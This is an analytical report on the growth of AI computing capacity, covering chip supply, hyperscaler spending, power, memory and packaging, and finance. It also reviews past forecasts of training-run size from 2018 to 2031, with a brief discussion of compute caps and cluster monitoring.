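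If additions grow at a steady rate, the growth rate of the total stock approaches that rate. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1 unit in the first year and then multiplies its sales by 2.5 each year. Its annual sales are 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units, so its cumulative sales are 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4. The total grows 3.5-fold in the second year, 2.8-fold in the third and 2.6-fold in the fourth, approaching 2.5-fold. It grows faster at first only because the initial stock is so small. For AI chips, the two rates are now nearly equal, so the stock can triple every year again only if additions grow faster.

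A slowdown in additions takes time to show in the stock. Starting from 53 million H100e at the end of 2026:

| Additions after 2026 | Stock at end of 2027, in millions of H100e | Stock at end of 2028 | Growth of stock in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5-fold a year | 137 | 344 | 2.5-fold |
| Grow 1.5-fold a year | 103 | 178 | 1.7-fold |
| Stay at 33 million a year | 87 | 120 | 1.4-fold |

Epoch AI found some evidence that additions have slowed since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had recorded no sales of Rubin, its next generation, by the end of July 2026. But Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled its shipments between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. The whole world bought only about twice that much in the third quarter of 2025.

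### Spending and performance per dollar

Additions grow when buyers spend more or when each dollar buys more computation:

growth of additions = growth of spending × growth of performance per dollar

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that hyperscalers' capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and that chips' cost-effectiveness was improving by about 30% a year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). This is within the 2- to 3-fold growth in capacity that Epoch AI expected, but below the 2.5-fold growth observed in additions.

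The 30% is a long-run average for chips, whereas the capacity added depends on which chips companies buy. Epoch AI later calculated that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The figure is 45% without adjusting for inflation, and 1.7 × 1.45 gives 2.5, which matches the observed rate.

The match is less exact for 2025 alone. Spending on chips rose 1.63-fold, from about $120 billion to $196 billion in constant dollars, and performance per dollar rose 1.91-fold. Together these imply that capacity additions grew 3.1-fold, but measured in H100e they grew only 2.5-fold. Most of the difference probably comes from the units. The performance-per-dollar study multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. It ranks NVIDIA's GB300 about a third above the older GB200 per dollar, although the GB300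 costs more and has the same rated 8-bit speed, probably because the GB300 is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which H100e does not count. Measured in H100e, each dollar bought about 1.5 times as much capacity in 2025 as in 2024 (2.5 ÷ 1.63).

That pace is a poor guide to any single future year because improvement comes in steps. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Its Rubin chips could bring another step. Buyers can also gain by switching suppliers. Google pays only production costs and its manufacturing partners' margins for its TPUs, so by Epoch AI's figures a dollar it spends on a TPU v6e buys 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an NVIDIA GB300. Outside customers will pay more for TPUs than Google does.

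### The spending record

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The total comes from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a commentator's tally of the companies' results:

| Company | Third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
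|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | over 640 | 720–740 |

The four firms had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so the top of their guidance leaves at most about $225 billion for the fourth quarter, 7% more than they spent in the third. The total may be higher, because Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, while its quarterly figure also includes some leases.

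No company had given a spending figure for 2027 by the end of October, though Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in total. That would be a record, but the increase of about 37% over 2026 would be half the recent growth rate. With a 30 to 50% gain in performance per dollar, capacity additions would grow 1.8- to 2.1-fold, compared with 2.5-fold in recent years. The trend in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), which includes Oracle, points to spending of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

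Forecasts made early in a year have been too low. Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 AI capital expenditure rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to figures that Reuters compiled (The Next Web, 2026). So $1 trillion for 2027 may be a cautious estimate, unless one of the following limits slows spending.

### Electric power

Demand for power grows about as fast as spending on AI chips. Epoch AI finds that the watts needed per dollar of chips have stayed roughly constant, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at similar rates. Better chips therefore give a company more computation per gigawatt, but they do not reduce the power it needs for a given amount of spending.

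The chips sold in the first three quarters of 2025 had a combined power rating of about 5.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that servers, networks and cooling roughly double the power needed, so the chips sold in the whole year needed about 15 gigawatts. If the power needed for each year's new chips grows by 70% a year, it will be about 25 gigawatts in 2026 and 43 gigawatts in 2027.

Finding a site with that much power is harder than finding land. A utility first has to check whether its network can carry the load, and it may have to build new lines and substations. Developers who already hold a large grid connection, permits and equipment therefore have a scarce asset, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic's supplier Fluidstack assembled five sites from several developers to obtain 1.4 gigawatts, instead of waiting for one company to build everything.

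The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This evidence is selective, because projects that never obtained power are not among the largest sites. Still, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so power has not yet stopped the leading projects.

The optimistic case is that companies can generate much of the power themselves. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of an interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel expects the United States to add 20 gigawatts a year through gas-fired plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades, and says that power there "will not be a problem". Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. At that share, the country would need about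 18 gigawatts for the chips of 2026. Patel's figure would cover that, but not the 31 gigawatts needed for the chips of 2027.

Sceptics can extrapolate the trend to argue that it may not last. On the same rough basis, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 25 gigawatts. If the power added each year keeps growing by 70%, the total would pass 156 gigawatts during 2028, which is the demand that the consultancy McKinsey projects for 2030, according to The Information. Either power demand will grow much faster than McKinsey expects, or spending will slow before the total gets that high.

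### Packaging, memory and logic

An AI chip has three main components, and a shortage of any one limits production. Logic dies, small pieces of silicon cut from a larger wafer, do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside them, supplies data quickly enough to keep them working. Advanced packaging joins the two on a common base with very dense wiring. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the logic dies and does most of the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

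Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic dies. AI companies could get more logic dies by outbidding phone and laptop makers for TSMC's existing production. But they already used almost all the packaging and memory, so their supply of those could grow only as fast as manufacturers expanded production.

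Packaging and memory suppliers expanded quickly. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Both rose about 1.9-fold in 2025, while additions of computing capacity, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), rose 2.5-fold because newer chips delivered more computation per wafer and per dollar of memory. By the end of the year, memory was perhaps in shorter supply than packaging. A Micron executive called the mismatch between supply and demand the most significant in 25 years in the industry.

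In 2026, the shortage also reached logic dies. TSMC told investors in April that supply would remain tight for about three years, and that a new factory takes two to three years to build. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists the next three factories due to begin volume production: one in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, TSMC's second Arizona factory in the second half of that year, and its second factory in Japan in 2028. Mujtaba's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* reports that TSMC planned to spend that amount on expansion in 2026, yet its chief executive, C. C. Wei, expected shortages into 2027 and beyond. TSMC later raised its budget again because hyperscalers had raised theirs for 2027. Morningstar, an investment research firm, expects TSMC to charge more in 2027, so each dollar would buy less computation.

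Spare capacity for making logic chips is also temporary. If AI's demand for advanced wafers grows with spending, at 70% a year, it would rise from 12% of 2025 output to 20% of that output in 2026, 35% in 2027, 59% in 2028 and 100% in 2029. If TSMC and its rivals expand output by 20% a year, AI would use all of it around 2031. Competition will become severe well before then, because phone makers will pay a lot to keep some production. The newest AI chips also need TSMC's latest 3-nanometre process, which accounts for only part of this output. Patel likewise expects logic and memory to be the main bottlenecks by 2030, according to the interview summary.

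The computing capacity of TPUs shipped doubled in one quarter, which is the best recent evidence that production can still grow fast. Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips, roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful design. But Broadcom may have obtained packaging and memory that would otherwise have gone to another company. The total capacity added in the second half of 2026 will show whether overall supply has grown.

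### Construction and delivery

A data centre may be finished late even when chips and money are available. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, also said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

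Microsoft's $5 billion cut is small, and it matters more as evidence that a lack of money was not holding the company back. NVIDIA's Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, so $5 billion would buy about a tenth of a gigawatt. Microsoft still expected to spend more than $50 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $45 billion in the third.

A constant delay between the sale of chips and their operation lowers the number running at any moment but does not change how fast that number grows. Growth slows when the delay gets longer. If the stock of chips sold grew 2.6-fold in a year while the delay rose from one quarter to two, the number running would grow only about twofold that year. Growth would return to its earlier rate once the delay stopped lengthening, so construction problems are more likely to postpone capacity by months than to hold it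 down for years.

### Finance

Until 2026, hyperscalers could pay for their expansion out of operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to company filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 and found that the five hyperscalers' cash capital expenditure grew by 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew by 23%. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

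The prediction has been roughly right, though at some companies spending passed cash flow sooner than expected. Epoch AI's trends put the crossover in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. Fitzgerald found that free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) was already negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall was partly due to a European fine and the cost of TPUs that it was preparing to sell. Chittum reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the year.

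To cover the difference, companies are generally turning to debt, new shares and large leases, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that all five hyperscalers remain profitable. Profits fall more slowly than cash because companies spread the cost of a chip over several years in their accounts.

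Anthropic's expansion is the strongest case for optimism about capacity growth. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the project. Investors led by the private-equity firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go towards the debt, and the lenders have a claim on the hardware if the payments stop. Separate companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build the five data centres.

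Suppliers made most of this borrowing possible by sharing the risk. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the hardware debt. The largest protected portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are also repaid last. Google gave similar support to the data-centre loans. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit for frontier developers. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts the same way by the end of 2028. At Anthropic's cost of roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $900 billion.

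It is less clear whether this financing structure could support 20 gigawatts. Broadcom and Google also earn money from AI, so a fall in demand would reduce their income just as lenders called on their guarantees. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion on the first deal alone. Similar guarantees for 20 gigawatts could therefore total several hundred billion dollars.

Smaller cloud companies already find capital harder to obtain. The Information's introduction to a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda describes capital, rather than compute, as the primary bottleneck. These companies rent out chips and have no search or advertising business to support their borrowing, so their experience is weak evidence about Alphabet or Microsoft.

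### Which limit binds now, and which by 2030

In late 2026, growth seems to be limited mainly by supply rather than money. TSMC cannot meet its orders, Microsoft has more customers than capacity, and the price of renting chips rose by about 30% between January and May. If money were the main limit, some chips and data centres would lack buyers and rental prices would be falling. Chips are probably a tighter physical limit than power, because a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and a large data centre takes less than two. Power or construction delays can still limit a particular company more than chips do, as at Microsoft.

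Optimists expect chip production to still be the bottleneck in 2030, with power and capital growing fast enough to keep up. That would require spending to keep growing at its current pace. If capital expenditure reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then grew by 70% a year, it would be $4.9 trillion in 2030, or roughly 4% of world output. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of world output and says rapid growth is not guaranteed to continue after 2026. It argues that the leading developers could keep quadrupling their capacity each year only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

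Growth could slow even without a crash. If lenders stopped increasing their support and hyperscalers' spending grew only as fast as their operating cash flow, at 23% a year, capacity additions would grow 1.6- to 1.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold. Finance is therefore more likely to limit growth by 2030 than a shortage of factories or power plants, unless AI revenue grows fast enough to justify spending trillions of dollars a year. Companies can overcome such shortages by paying for more factories and plants a few years ahead, but they cannot keep raising their spending by 70% a year in an economy that grows by a few per cent.

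Limits on chip supply and on money will also be hard to tell apart. The chips available in 2030 will come from factories that TSMC and the memory makers must start building by about 2028, and they will build only enough to make the chips they expect customers to be able to pay for. If they are cautious about customers' finances, they will build too few factories, and companies will face a chip shortage in 2030.

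## Forecasts of the remaining headroom, from 2018 to 2031

Forecasters have usually been right that existing hardware allowed much larger training runs, but wrong about how soon developers would attempt them. Recent forecasts came close on the number of chips but were wrong about what share of them one run would use and how long it would last. Forecasts of a leading developer's run in 2027 range from 1.5 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP because they make different assumptions about that share and duration.

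### OpenAI's trend and Carey's reply

In 2018, OpenAI's "AI and Compute" reported that the computation used in the largest experiments had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth each year.

OpenAI thought the trend in training compute could continue for "several more years", largely because companies could buy far more chips for training or move chips to it from inference. The largest runs used hardware that had cost only a few million dollars, and most neural-network computation went to inference. The world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so the absolute limits were a long way off.

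In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) replied that the trend would soon become unaffordable. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. The computation used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year, but the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so by Carey's calculation the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, it would take 3.5 to 4.5 years to reach about $20 billion, which was the research budget of the richest technology companies and 2,000 times AlphaGo Zero's cost. The US government could sustain the trend for five to six years by spending 1% of GDP. Much cheaper specialised chips might add another three or four years.

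The "AI and Compute" trend ended long before the money to continue it ran out. A 2021 analysis, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the computation used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told a congressional hearing in 2018 that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years. If it had, the largest run by mid-2023 would have used about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, nearly 4,000 times GPT-4's total.

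OpenAI's own history of the trend suggests why it broke. Researchers used one to eight chips per experiment from 2012 to 2014, and 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016. Going from one chip to a hundred multiplies an experiment's compute by 100 without anyone making more chips, but a field can do this only once. Carey's upper bound has held. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $1.1 billion, about an eighteenth of what Carey thought a company could spend in 2018.

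### Jones and the overhang of 2020

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million in computation. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones compared this with the roughly $100 billion a year that Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent on research and capital investment. Jones defined an overhang as a period in which people could build far more powerful AI but haven't realised it. He argued that a company could easily find $1 billion for a model 100 times larger, and might do so within months.

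Jones also checked the supply of chips. The hardware for GPT-3 was worth about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales, so a run 100 times larger would take a whole quarter's supply, and several companies could not attempt one at once. Jones thought this shortage would be hard to fix within months.

The headroom existed, but developers took years to use it. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 reached nearly 70 times that in March 2023, Gemini 1.0 Ultra passed 100 times in December 2023, and Grok 3 passed 1,000 times in February 2025. Jones was closer on price, expecting a thousandfold increase to cost about $1 billion. Astra used about 3,000 times GPT-3's compute and cost roughly that much.

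A commenter on Jones's essay attributed the delay at the time to Google's researchers, who had the money but, unlike OpenAI's, did not believe that simply enlarging a model would work. Nine months later, Jones conceded that people with large budgets had been much harder to convince than expected.

### CSET's ceiling

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated that if OpenAI's trend continued, the cost of a record model would exceed US GDP in June 2026. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027.

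They also estimated that data centres received 35 million AI accelerators a year and kept them for three years. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 one model would need all of those chips running non-stop for three years. That comes to 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the speed they assumed, 163 trillion operations per second per chip.

This fleet estimate was far too high. It equals about 43 million H100s at 40% utilisation, whereas Epoch AI's later figures imply that the chips Epoch tracks were equivalent to only about 0.3 million H100s at the end of 2022. Lohn and Musser had assumed that data centres' share of NVIDIA's unit sales matched their share of its revenue, and warned that this gave too high a number. The error hardly affected their argument, because when demand grows about tenfold a year, a fleet estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only a year.

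CSET was right that the trend could not last and that it had probably slowed already. Its estimate of at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a hypothetical GPT-4 was also good, at about twice what OpenAI used for the real one. It was too pessimistic in expecting future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in computation, as the record for training compute has grown about 45-fold since GPT-4.

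### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast started from supply instead of extrapolating demand until it became absurd. For each possible bottleneck, Epoch AI estimated what would be available by 2030 and converted it into the largest feasible run:

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
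| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100e | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within each training step | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Taking the constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Extending the historical trend of fourfold annual growth for six years from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives the same figure.

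Training compute has kept pace with the forecast so far, counting from the forecast's publication in August 2024. Fourfold growth a year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 9 × 10²⁶ by September 2026, almost exactly the estimate for Astra. The match is partly luck, because the record was already eight months old when the forecast was published. Counting from the release of Gemini 1.0 Ultra gives 2.3 × 10²⁷, about 2.5 times Astra's total. The record would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from Astra to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

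Chip supply should allow a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If yearly additions grow only 1.5-fold a year after 2026, manufacturers will have sold about 455 million H100e by the end of 2030. In its power calculation, Epoch AI assumed that the largest company would hold 33% of AI capacity and could put 80% of that into one run, which is 26% of the total. At that share, a single run would have about 118 million H100e, more than the 100 million that Epoch AI thought sufficient for a run of this size.

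The 26% figure is much harder to defend. Astra needed only 1 to 2% of the world's running chips for 100 days, depending on when OpenAI trained it. Epoch AI described what a determined company could do and left open whether any company would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still forecast that growth would continue through the decade. It listed investor sentiment, regulation, supply bottlenecks and the automation of research as the most credible reasons growth might depart from the trend.

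### AI 2027's training runs

The compute forecast that accompanied the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 is the easiest to check, because it gives dates and inputs for each run. Its hardware estimates were good. AI 2027 predicted a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold by then and perhaps 16 million were running. It also predicted that the leading company would use an average of 1 million during 2025, and OpenAI went from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million that year.

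The forecast overestimated the size of training runs. It projected a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026, but the largest run in that period was still Grok 4's, which used about an eighth of that amount. Even Astra, seven months later, used less than a quarter of it.

AI 2027 forecast 4.3 times Astra's estimated training compute because it assumed more chips and a longer run. It gave the leading company 9% of the world's chips and put 40% of those into training, or 650,000 H100e for eight months at 30% utilisation. OpenAI's statements about Astra suggest about 253,000 H100e for 109 days at 40%. The forecast therefore had 2.6 times as many chips and a run 2.2 times as long, but three-quarters of the utilisation (2.6 × 2.2 × 0.75 = 4.3). The length of Astra's run is inferred from its estimated total compute, so the split between these factors is less certain than their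 product.

AI 2027 described its figures for chip production and distribution as "uncertain but informed", and its figures for how a company would use its chips as a best guess. Both descriptions have proved accurate. The next training run it projected, 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by March 2027, would take OpenAI's whole late-2026 fleet more than 100 days and is almost certainly too high as well.

Training runs eventually stop growing in the scenario, which has no large pretraining runs in 2027. By the end of that year, training's share of the leading company's chips falls to 20%, while experiments take 35%. A developer that followed this path would leave most of its headroom for larger training runs unused because it had found a better use for the chips.

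### How fast developers' share can grow

A developer can outgrow the industry only until it holds most of the industry's chips. In Epoch AI's illustration from May 2026, two developers start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples. If s is their starting share, g their yearly growth and w the world's, then:

share after t years = s × (g ÷ w)ᵗ

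The two developers' share of chips grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3), so it doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) = 2.4 years. After five years it is 0.20 × (4/3)⁵ = 84%. Epoch AI rounds these results to 2.5 years and about 80%. At this rate, the two developers would hold every chip after 5.6 years.

The date depends heavily on the growth rates:

| Starting share | Developers' growth | World's growth | Doubling time, in years | Years to reach 80% |
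|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 15% | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 45% (five developers) | 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 | 9.7 |

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives the 2.6-fold rate for the year to November 2026. Slower growth in the world's stock brings the limit closer if the developers keep quadrupling theirs, but the estimates for 2026 suggest that they haven't. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025 and may have 8.0 to 8.9 million at the end of 2026, an increase of 2.7- to 3.0-fold, while the world's running stock grew about 2.5-fold. Their share therefore rose from about 18% to between 20 and 22%, and at that pace it would take 7 to 16 years to reach 80%.

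OpenAI's plans do not suggest much faster growth. Epoch AI reports that the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, before counting gains from more efficient chips. Much of the world's other capacity is also committed under long-term contracts, although a developer can buy access to it, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1.

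Once the developers' share stops rising, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the computing capacity added worldwide quadruples each year too. With chip performance per dollar improving by 30 to 50% a year, spending would have to roughly triple each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $7 trillion to $9 trillion in 2029.

The same formula applies to one training run's share of its developer's own fleet. A run of Astra's size would take about 5% of the chips that OpenAI may have at the end of 2026, for 100 days. It could grow 9.5-fold before it took half of them, the level that Josh You called irresponsible. If runs grew fivefold a year, they would take half the fleet in 4.4 years with a fleet that triples annually, in 3.2 years with one that grows 2.5-fold, and in 2.2 years with one that grows 1.8-fold, so between early 2029 and spring 2031. If runs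 kept growing 1.6-fold a year, as they have since Grok 3, their share of the fleet would shrink and never reach half.

### Nesov's projections to 2031

Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, projected the largest pretraining runs from the electrical power that a leading developer might control. He assumed three months of training at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic:

| Year of model | Power used for pretraining, in gigawatts | Developer's total at the end of the previous year | Run, in FLOP | Growth on previous year |
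|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 | 1 to 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | |
| 2027 | 1 | 3 to 4 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4.6-fold |
| 2028 | 3 | 10 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3.3-fold |
| 2029 | 5 | 17 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4.0-fold |
| 2030 | 7 | 28 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.3-fold |
| 2031 | 11 | 40 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.2-fold |

In the forecast, the compute used in a training run grows about fourfold a year until 2029 and 1.7-fold a year after that. Pretraining takes 25 to 30% of the developer's power for nearly the whole period, so the power supply and the chips' efficiency limit how fast runs can grow. The jump in 2029 comes from NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which are much faster than their predecessors at 8-bit arithmetic.

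Nesov cut the 2027 figure after Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute. In his reply to backslashN on 5 December, he put Anthropic's next large pretraining run at about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, a quarter of his earlier projection. The change of number format explains a factor of two, and the remaining factor of two implies fewer chips or a shorter run.

He revised only that run, but the number format would matter even more for later runs. Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while earlier chips were twice as fast. If developers still trained in 16-bit in 2029, the projection for that year would fall from 8 × 10²⁸ to 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the same number of chips. An H100e of Rubin capacity would then provide less than half as much training compute as an H100e of today's chips.

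### Will a run pass 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027?

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's public question *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will publish a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. The answer will be based on a statement by the developer or, if there is none, on an estimate by Epoch AI, even a speculative one.

Astra is only 6% short, well within the uncertainty of its estimate, so a small revision could settle the US half of the question without a new model. A new model could also easily settle it, provided that OpenAI released it in time and someone could estimate its size. The 400,000 chips reported for Astra's successor would deliver 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month.

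A yes is much less likely on the separate half of the question that covers developers outside the United States. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 292,000 H100 equivalents for 100 days. Chinese companies together owned about 1 million at the end of 2025, so a single company would have needed more than a quarter of them.

Epoch AI's extrapolation gives about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts are probably too high, even if the largest runs keep growing, because Anthropic's disclosure suggests that many leading models will stay below that threshold.

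### What slower growth would do to capabilities

The effect of slower growth in training compute on capabilities depends on whether algorithms keep improving. Suppose compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same gain in capability. If growth in compute drops to twofold and efficiency is unaffected, effective compute still grows sixfold a year, and a gain that used to take two years takes 2.9.

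If algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion as growth in compute does, because researchers need ever larger experiments, the same gain takes 4.3 years. Barnett's finding that the compute behind important innovations doubled every year supports this slower case. Kaplan's argument that research is becoming more productive supports the faster one. AI systems that do more of the research could also offset part of the slowdown.

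CSET's 2022 forecast was pessimistic. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet 25-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, while training compute grew 300,000-fold. Epoch AI now estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, which makes algorithms a much better substitute for compute than they appeared in 2022.

Nesov's projections use a different method but imply a similar slowdown. He estimates that a 2028 model would have about 20 times the effective pretraining compute of a 2026 model, and would improve on it by about as much as Mythos 5 improves on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gain from 2028 to 2031 would be about a third smaller and take three years instead of two, so yearly progress from pretraining would fall by more than half.

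A shortage of data is part of the reason. Nesov now assumes 200 trillion tokens of unique data, half of it text, and calculates that the 2031 model would need 15 times as much. An earlier essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, found a nearer shortage. A hypothetical training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with a model that uses few of its parameters at a time, would need 400 trillion tokens, more than the whole unfiltered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Nesov cautions that a sudden advance in methods could invalidate all of this.

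### Deliberate restraint

None of these projections accounts for a developer that has the chips and the money but chooses to wait. Anthropic provides a small example, having delayed its next frontier pretraining run by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

One such delay barely changes a forecast. If the record would otherwise grow fivefold a year, a six-week delay lowers it by a factor of 1.2, or 0.08 orders of magnitude. Recurring delays matter more. Two of the recent records each came 14 months after the one before. If every generation brought the same increase but took 17 months instead of 14, growth would fall from fivefold to 3.8-fold a year.

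A cap on the size of training runs would have a larger effect, and would also widen the gap between runs and fleets. If governments limited runs to 10²⁷ FLOP while OpenAI's fleet kept tripling each year, the largest run the fleet could complete in 100 days would grow from 18 times the cap at the end of 2026 to 160 times at the end of 2028. Lifting the cap would then allow a sudden jump in run size. Developers might buy fewer chips under a cap, but they would still need many to serve customers and do research.

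Anthropic's disclosure also complicates proposals that rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN describes one, Plan A, in which developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to use them. If 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a frontier model, the equivalent of 29,000 H100s can train one in 100 days, and a secret project is easier to hide. Another commenter in the thread infers that an agreed pause could not last as long as the plan's designers thought.

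Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. By his estimates, matching Fable 5 with Anthropic's newer methods would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. But each further improvement lowers that figure, so a limit on training compute would have to fall too. The limit on pretraining loss that Larsen and colleagues analysed avoids this problem, because a developer with better methods would reach it sooner. However, it leaves post-training unrestricted.

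### The assumption that divides the forecasts

| Forecast | Largest run expected | Resources assumed for it | Outcome, or growth needed from Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Tenfold growth for several more years | Chips moved from inference, or bought | Less than one doubling by 2021 |
| Carey, 2018 | End of the trend within 3.5 to 10 years | $20 billion to $200 billion | Trend ended almost at once |
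| Jones, 2020 | 100 times GPT-3 within months | About $1 billion | Reached in 2023 |
| CSET, 2022 | OpenAI's trend impossible by the end of 2025 | Every data-centre chip for three years | Trend had already ended |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030 | 26% of AI capacity, two to nine months | 3.5-fold a year |
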